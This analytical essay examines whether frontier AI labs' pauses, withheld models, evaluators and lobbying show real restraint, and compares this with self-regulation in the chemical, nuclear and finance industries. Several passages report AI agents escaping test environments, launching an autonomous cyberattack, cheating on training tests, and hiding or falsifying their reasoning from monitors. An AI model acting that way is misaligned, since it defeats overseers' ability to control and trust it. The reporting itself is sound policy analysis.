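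Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Dearnaley defends Anthropic with a calculation. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if any other company does. Anthropic would then double the risk, from 20% to 40%, by stopping alone. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on Anthropic being right that it is the safer company. The head of every lab can believe the same about their own company, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop.

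### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

OpenAI had slowed its training before Anthropic did. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some of the work had restarted by the time of the disclosure, but the largest planned run remained on hold. In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents had escaped from a secure test environment for a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 28 September it held back a finished model because its own researchers had raised security concerns (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

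These pauses came at a bad time for OpenAI. 刘 notes that its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, which disappointed some shareholders, while its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. But the pauses were less voluntary than Anthropic's delay. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) links the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face, and a company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has good business reasons to stop and find out why. Continuing could have led to another attack, lawsuits and a ban.

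Outsiders could confirm that the attack had happened, which makes OpenAI's reason for pausing more credible, but they could not confirm what the pause achieved. Chinese internet users quoted by 刘 asked what evidence would let outsiders judge whether OpenAI's systems were now secure. Some worried that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so customers would not have noticed the pause for months.

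Each lab's delay may also have made the other's less damaging. Dearnaley thinks OpenAI lost about as much time that autumn as Anthropic was now giving up. A lab that waits while its closest rival is also held up loses little ground, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is when profit-seeking firms can hold back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Google DeepMind seemed to be pressing ahead. The day before Amodei's announcement, it credited AI's work on improving itself for a leap in the ability of its Gemini model, according to Constantin.

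OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to count as restraint. Altman told Fortune in September that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better while private, as Berkowitz reports. The argument is reasonable because a private company doesn't have to explain a slow quarter to public investors. A listing could also have raised tens of billions of dollars, as Anthropic's did two months later.

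But OpenAI had other reasons to delay listing its shares. It was losing almost two dollars for every dollar of sales and growing more slowly than Anthropic. Listing would also have required it to publish detailed accounts shortly before it lowered the revenue figure it was giving investors. Any company in that position might have waited. OpenAI continued to raise money privately, so the delay did not deprive it of funds to build faster. Outsiders can't verify why it hasn't listed.

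### Keeping a model from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

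No law required this restriction, and outsiders could easily check it by trying to buy access. Anthropic gave up sales of its best model and risked a rival selling a similar one first. But it is unclear how large those sales would have been. Mythos Preview needed a lot of computing power, and after the free credits Anthropic charged five times as much for it as for its next-best model, Opus. With chips in short supply, the company could not have served everyone who wanted it.

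The restriction also protected Anthropic. If criminals had used the model to break into banks, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably emergency legislation. The partners were large businesses of the kind Anthropic most wants as customers, and they got an early look at what the model could do. The restriction did not stop Anthropic from using the model in its own research. Anthropic may have acted mainly out of concern for other people's security, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

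In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. It had no product to sell at the time, so it had little revenue to lose. Anthropic had a first version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal, but it ended once a rival had gone ahead.

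### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have at least produced findings that outsiders can read. In October 2026 the company agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, The Straits Times reports. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to Ortutay, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason.

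The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was calling for a slower pace, and it came out in the month of the company's share offering. Publishing it counts in favour of the arrangement. But the finding may not have hurt Anthropic with investors. Its prospectus had presented AI that improves AI as central to its business, so evidence that this was already working could make the shares more attractive.

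The evaluators have not yet faced a hard case. That would happen if they concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic's managers wanted to go ahead, and the public learned of the disagreement before the company decided. So far, giving METR access has taken some staff time and required Anthropic to give up some secrecy, a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

### The race to the top

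Restraint by one lab removes only part of the danger, as Gan's model illustrates, so Anthropic's strategy depends on changing what the others do. Amodei describes three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. They may match its practices because they compete with it for staff, and sometimes for customers. And when Anthropic publishes detailed analyses of risk, the public and governments can oversee the whole industry better. He says the aim is to make the total risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist, and denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

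One could test this by looking for a practice that requires some sacrifice, that Anthropic adopted first, and that its rivals adopted later specifically because they were losing recruits or customers. There are several candidates.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | What else could explain the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 | The British government asked labs for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit |
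| Extra safeguards against help with biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI in July 2025 | OpenAI's own framework required them once a model became capable enough |
| Limiting a model with strong hacking skills to vetted users | April 2026 | OpenAI, a week later | OpenAI had begun a vetted-access programme in February |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | The White House accord called for similar steps that month | The government wanted commitments from the industry |

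The dates fit Amodei's account, since Anthropic moved first, or nearly first, each time. But each of the four practices has another plausible explanation, and a government was involved in two of them. The safeguards against biological weapons are the best example of a practice that has drawbacks for the company, because they need computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. But the two companies had similar models and similar fears, so they might have acted alike without watching each other.

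Anthropic was also the first of the three labs to adopt a less welcome practice, a clause that lets a lab relax its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic's clause appeared in October 2024, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared in 2025. The order of dates is as much evidence that Anthropic's example can lower other labs' standards as that it raises them, but the dates alone don't prove either.

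Better evidence would come from inside the other companies, such as a manager's account of adopting a practice to stop losing candidates. What recruits tell the companies they turn down is less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise what Anthropic values. The rejected company may then get a false idea of what matters to recruits. If it becomes more careful as a result, that is still good, but it would probably drop the practice once it learned that few candidates cared.

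Mowshowitz's main objection is that a lab has to build frontier models to lead by example, and so pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has brought the whole industry closer to AI that improves itself. In the main scenario of Gan's model, a third lab adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which suggests that a careful lab would have to inspire enough caution to remove that much risk before its presence did any net good.

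That comparison assumes that without Anthropic there would be one fewer lab. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, or another company had taken its place, the race might have been just as fast and less careful, though there is no way to test this. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to give up the lead. A lab that stayed slightly behind would speed up the race less and could still publish its methods and attract careful staff. But money would be a problem, because customers pay most for the best model.

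### When restraint pays for itself

The race to the top is in tension with using Anthropic's restraint as evidence against the profit motive. If careful practices attract staff and customers, as Amodei says, they are partly good business. In September he wrote that Anthropic wanted AI companies to compete on safety. The better this works, the less a lab sacrifices by being careful, and the less we can infer from its care about what it would do when safety and profit conflict.

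Suppose a three-month delay would cost a lab $2 billion in sales but lower the chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points, and such an accident would drive away business customers worth $30 billion. The delay would save the lab an expected $3 billion, so an owner who cared only about money would choose it. If the delay lowered the chance by only five points, it would save an expected $1.5 billion, and the same owner would refuse, even if the accident would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people.

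Reputation, the trust of business customers and the fear of lawsuits can therefore lead labs to restrain themselves, and the public benefits whatever the motive. But these incentives produce only as much restraint as is profitable, which is probably very little when the risk is a rare catastrophe, as Trout argued.

The stock market's response to Anthropic's delay makes this harder to sort out. Ortutay reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, which added about $190 billion to the company's value according to a South Korean market report, 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The report suggests that investors trusted the company more, but also that they were buying cheaply after the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. Alphabet's shares rose 7.4% the same day, so some of Anthropic's gain may have been unrelated to the delay.

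Anthropic may not have expected its shares to rise on the day it announced the delay. The announcement came eleven days after its listing, when its shares were already weak, and many managers would have feared a fall. A company's expected loss is better evidence of its motives than its actual loss. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

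January should be a better test of the training delay, because Anthropic has promised to extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by then. If a rival has released a much stronger model and investors have become impatient, an extension would be expensive and hard to explain as good business.

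## What insiders, experts and lobbying records show

When a lab announces a pause or changes a promise, the public sees the outcome but not the argument that led to it. Some people involved in such arguments have since spoken about them, occasionally to their own detriment.

### The 2024 letter and the exit agreements

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four who still worked there, and two were from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special forms of corporate governance were not enough to change this.

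The signatories wanted freedom to speak because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked the labs to stop punishing criticism about risk, set up an anonymous channel to boards and regulators, and accept that staff might go public if that channel failed.

The signatories' claim about financial incentives deserves some weight because they knew the companies well. But the letter contains no example of a safety decision that money changed. They may have had examples they could not share, since most had signed confidentiality agreements and six withheld their names.

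In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred employees from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take such shares back. OpenAI said it had never used that power, dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises not to disparage the company. Anthropic acknowledged that July that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises, and told those who had signed them that they could speak about safety.

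The threat in OpenAI's exit agreements could keep people quiet even if nobody carried it out. Reporters hear mostly from unhappy employees, but the agreements discouraged criticism, so the public record from before mid-2024 may leave out some of OpenAI's best-informed critics.

Former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their seats after the board crisis of November 2023, reached a broader conclusion. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments should therefore regulate. They had once hoped that OpenAI's unusual structure would work, and argued that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI. Their successors on the board replied that an outside review had not traced the crisis to safety concerns. Toner and McCauley saw the events at first hand, but they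 were on the losing side, and one company's crisis can't show that every such structure would fail.

### Staff warnings in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in a post on X and called for a pause in AI development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. He left two months before Anthropic listed its shares, so resigning may have cost him money, though he could have kept any shares he had already earned. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies used his post to promote their own safety work.

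Some supporters of a slowdown did not want a pause. Amodei took the goal of his essay that month from an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and wrote that pacing would not mean halting training.

Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had learned to cheat on the tests used to reward them during training, and some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it.

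Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

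Two dozen sources are a lot for one article, and six days later Amodei announced delays to training and releases, which confirmed part of what they said. But "many employees" could mean 5% of the staff or 50%, and the anonymous sources chose to speak, so they may not be typical. Their account of how the models behaved is stronger evidence than their fear about the executives, because it describes tests the companies had run, while the fear is a prediction about a choice the executives had not yet made.

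### What the chief executives asked for

The leaders' calls came in two waves. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. in Washington. Berkowitz records that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and that Altman and Hassabis both backed the idea by evening. On 30 November, the leaders' requests were more specific and differed more from one another. The table uses Berkowitz for September and VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, for November.

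| | 12 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and international coordination | A US law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a wait before new models help build the next ones, with government power to block training or release |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | With Greg Brockman, shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of safeguards before each new threshold |
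| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | A global pact, proposed by the British prime minister, to keep humans in control of AI |

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in the same week as the November calls that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither article lists Meta among the companies that joined in.

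Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted AI labs to agree on limits. In their memo, they call for "evolving limits" and propose tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They also ask labs to demonstrate safeguards before going further, so Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, seems too harsh in thinking that OpenAI's wording amounted to no limit at all. But a limit won't restrain the labs if they can raise it whenever it gets in their way.

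Amodei warned in his September essay that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute, and he repeated the point in November. Chief executives rarely say this about their own industry, but he was also asking for rules that would bind his rivals, and the claim supports that request.

Karpf agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. ABC News suggests other motives, including winning public favour before the midterm elections and raising money through share listings. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the outlet that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. A company that expects a crackdown also has reason to propose a milder one, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already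 pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

The warnings can still be true despite these motives, but a public call for regulation is weak evidence of what a company would sacrifice, because the company gives up little until a legislature acts on it.

### What 272 experts thought

People who don't work at a lab have less to gain from describing it favourably. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

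For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

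| Risk | Average severity out of 5, carrying on as now | Chance of catastrophe, carrying on as now | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which AI developers or states hurry, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity of the 24 risks. In the panel's estimates, pragmatic efforts cut its chance of catastrophe by nearly 60%, compared with a little over 40% for the other two. The panel may therefore have thought a race easier to control than the capabilities of the resulting systems. However, Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined a strict law and another a voluntary code.

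The definition includes races between states, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the danger from profit-seeking alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low, so the cyberattack that Amodei fears, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would count even if nobody died.

Experts agreed more about who should act than about how severe the risks were. Saeri and colleagues counted a responsibility rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. For most risks, the panel reached a consensus that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible. It gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings. But experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was. When they each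 picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, no risk was chosen by more than 27% of the panel, and competitive dynamics was not among the five most chosen.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough. They cite the same externality that appears in the economic models, along with experts' written comments about race pressure. The survey included no question about which remedies would work.

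The panel is also not fully independent of the economic models. The study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, include The Anh Han, who helped build the SAFE and UNSAFE race model, and Cristian Trout, who wrote about insurance and AI safety. People who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The study is good evidence that concern about racing extends well beyond a few disgruntled employees, but it does not measure how much racing occurs.

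### How the labs responded to actual bills

A company's position on a bill nearing a vote reveals more about what it wants than its general statements about regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety precautions for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

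Federal pre-emption would stop states from enforcing laws like these. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | A founder worried that an early version was too broad; the company welcomed the signed one | Opposed the ten-year ban, but would let a federal transparency standard replace state laws |
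| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead | Welcomed the signed version | Asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government |
| Google | Opposed it | No public endorsement | No public endorsement | Supported it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a step towards balanced regulation after the signing | An industry group it co-founded called the bill unworkable | Lobbied for the ten-year ban, the Financial Times reported |
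| xAI | Musk said California should probably pass it | No known position | No known position | No known position |

The labs were generally friendlier to bills that required less of them. OpenAI opposed the strictest bill, tried to soften the next, and welcomed the RAISE Act after New York's governor brought it closer to California's law. One would expect this of companies protecting their profits, but it also fits a sincere belief that early, detailed rules would do more harm than good, which is roughly how the companies explained their positions.

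Anthropic's record has matched its essays more closely than OpenAI's has, though not completely. In 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, and legislators narrowed that power. By November 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic and others had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because these "felt like all that was possible". Yet California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which was stronger than a transparency law, with only qualified support from Anthropic. AI models were much weaker then, so the company may also have changed its mind about the danger.

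Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to explain by profit alone, since the bill would probably have covered xAI's models. It might have burdened his rivals more, but nothing in the public record establishes his motive.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal lobbying reports show that Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta spent about $13 million over the same period, judging from the quarterly figures in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

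The totals don't show whether a company lobbied for or against safety rules. Much of the money may have gone to other issues, since Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's was about 0.02% of its revenue.

Even so, spending is rising quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia spent a combined total of about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Its figures are higher than those above and aren't comparable with them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation, but the campaign records show that some of it was not.

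Those records reveal more, because the two main campaign networks disagree about regulation. Both are built around super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on US elections but cannot legally coordinate with candidates.

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
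- Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. That total excludes the super PACs Meta set up for state elections.

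The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes state regulation of AI, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which supports it, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

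The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI financed opposite sides on AI regulation. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, so they should want much the same laws if profit alone decided their politics. Their leaders may hold different beliefs about the danger, or Anthropic may expect to gain from rules it already follows, which is the suspicion behind the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's donations show that it wants more regulation than OpenAI's president does, but they don't show why.

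Brockman's case shows the clearest contrast between what an insider says and what he funds. He signed the November memo asking for limits on superintelligence after helping to pay for a network that campaigned for light regulation. These positions are compatible, since someone may want shared limits on the most powerful systems and still dislike fifty sets of state rules. He also gave as an individual, not on OpenAI's behalf. But the network tried to defeat a legislator who had written a fairly modest safety law, and he is not known to have spent a comparable sum on passing a stronger federal one.

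The networks became more cautious after New York. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of Leading the Future's later money went to safe seats, where it could earn a future legislator's goodwill but was unlikely to change the result. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

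## How self-regulation worked in other industries

The frontier labs have regulated themselves for only a few years, too short a time to measure the effect on safety. Chemical companies, nuclear plant operators, stockbrokers and aircraft makers have done it for decades, and in some cases researchers could compare companies that made promises with those that didn't.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

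In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had reason to worry about careless ones. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

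The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to achieve any particular results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies set their own targets, graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

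King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, counting a pound of arsenic 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.

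Firms that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and their plants tended to pollute more than similar plants. They did not catch up afterwards. Compared with the three years before the programme, the annual decline in emissions sped up by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, the members' shortfall relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore more confident that Responsible Care didn't help than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly.

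King and Lenox's explanation is that when nobody checks compliance, a company can adopt the codes on paper, skip the expensive part and still benefit from membership. A company with a poor record gains most from looking like everyone else, and after an accident it can tell a court that it followed accepted practice. This explanation fits the members' records, but the study did not find that dirty firms rushed to join the programme after 1990. Poor performers might also have joined to learn from better ones, although in that case they should have improved faster.

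Later research on pollution found similar or worse results. One study estimated that toxic emissions from 1988 to 2001 were about 16% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants. The results on accidents are much more favorable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69%. Another method in the paper gave only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

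The two results are compatible if companies follow a code more closely when they bear the harm themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the company.

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. So a scheme can calm the public and investors without reducing its members' pollution.

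### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the industry had responded to the criticism by replacing its old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed certification from an outside body. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the reforms seemed to have helped, because members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste.

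Studies with several more years of data were less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period. Accidents are rare enough that a study could miss a small benefit, but a large benefit should have appeared in at least one of these studies.

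One likely reason is that an auditor can certify a company's procedures without asking how much it emits. An AI auditor who checks only whether a lab followed its own safety framework could likewise approve the lab without asking how much risk it creates, since the lab chose what the framework requires.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). By 2011, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other utilities,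 who know where a plant is likely to cut corners. INPO grades each plant and gives the results to the utility in confidence, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

For *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees interviewed more than a hundred people about this system. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and the change afterwards as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title comes from INPO's founding chairman, who said "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed every plant, so each utility had a selfish reason to care how the others ran theirs.

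INPO also had ways to punish a utility that ignored it. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad inspection could cost a utility money. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. King and Lenox note that INPO twice showed the agency its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the agency ordered a shutdown. Utilities knew that if they didn't resolve problems privately with INPO, they could have to deal with the government publicly.

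INPO's effect on the improvement is hard to separate from other causes. Every utility with a reactor joined, which left no outsiders for comparison, and the federal government tightened its own rules and enforcement after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up for years without INPO or federal inspectors stopping it.

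The offshore oil industry's trade body, the American Petroleum Institute, both lobbied for the industry and wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010, the national commission on the spill concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that the lobbying had compromised the standards. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could already meet. The institute had also spent years resisting a rule that would have made companies show they had a complete safety management system.

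The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. British and Norwegian regulators demanded more of those companies. Differences in equipment or local habits may explain part of the gap, but a company's safety record evidently depends on more than its own values.

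### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked what separates sincere promises to self-regulate from empty ones. They studied whether compliance improved at American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found and reported their own violations.

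Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to self-regulate when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of violations were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a useful addition to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

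The finding about threats complicates the usual advice that governments should use threats to make companies behave. A company that makes a promise to avoid a threat may lose interest in keeping it once the threat has passed, whereas routine inspection continues. The government does not routinely inspect the AI companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026. If the finding about past violators also holds for AI, promises will change behaviour least at the labs with the weakest records, which are the labs the others cite when they loosen their own rules.

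### Sharing the checks between industry and government

In finance, Congress gave self-regulation legal force. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that inspects American stockbrokers and writes rules for them. Almost any firm that sells securities to the public has to join. FINRA can fine its members or expel them. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public, whereas a chemical company expelled from its trade association could have carried on as before. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a similar body for AI.

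Two regulators can inspect the same firm and still miss a fraud. The SEC and FINRA's predecessor both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he was running one of the largest frauds in history.

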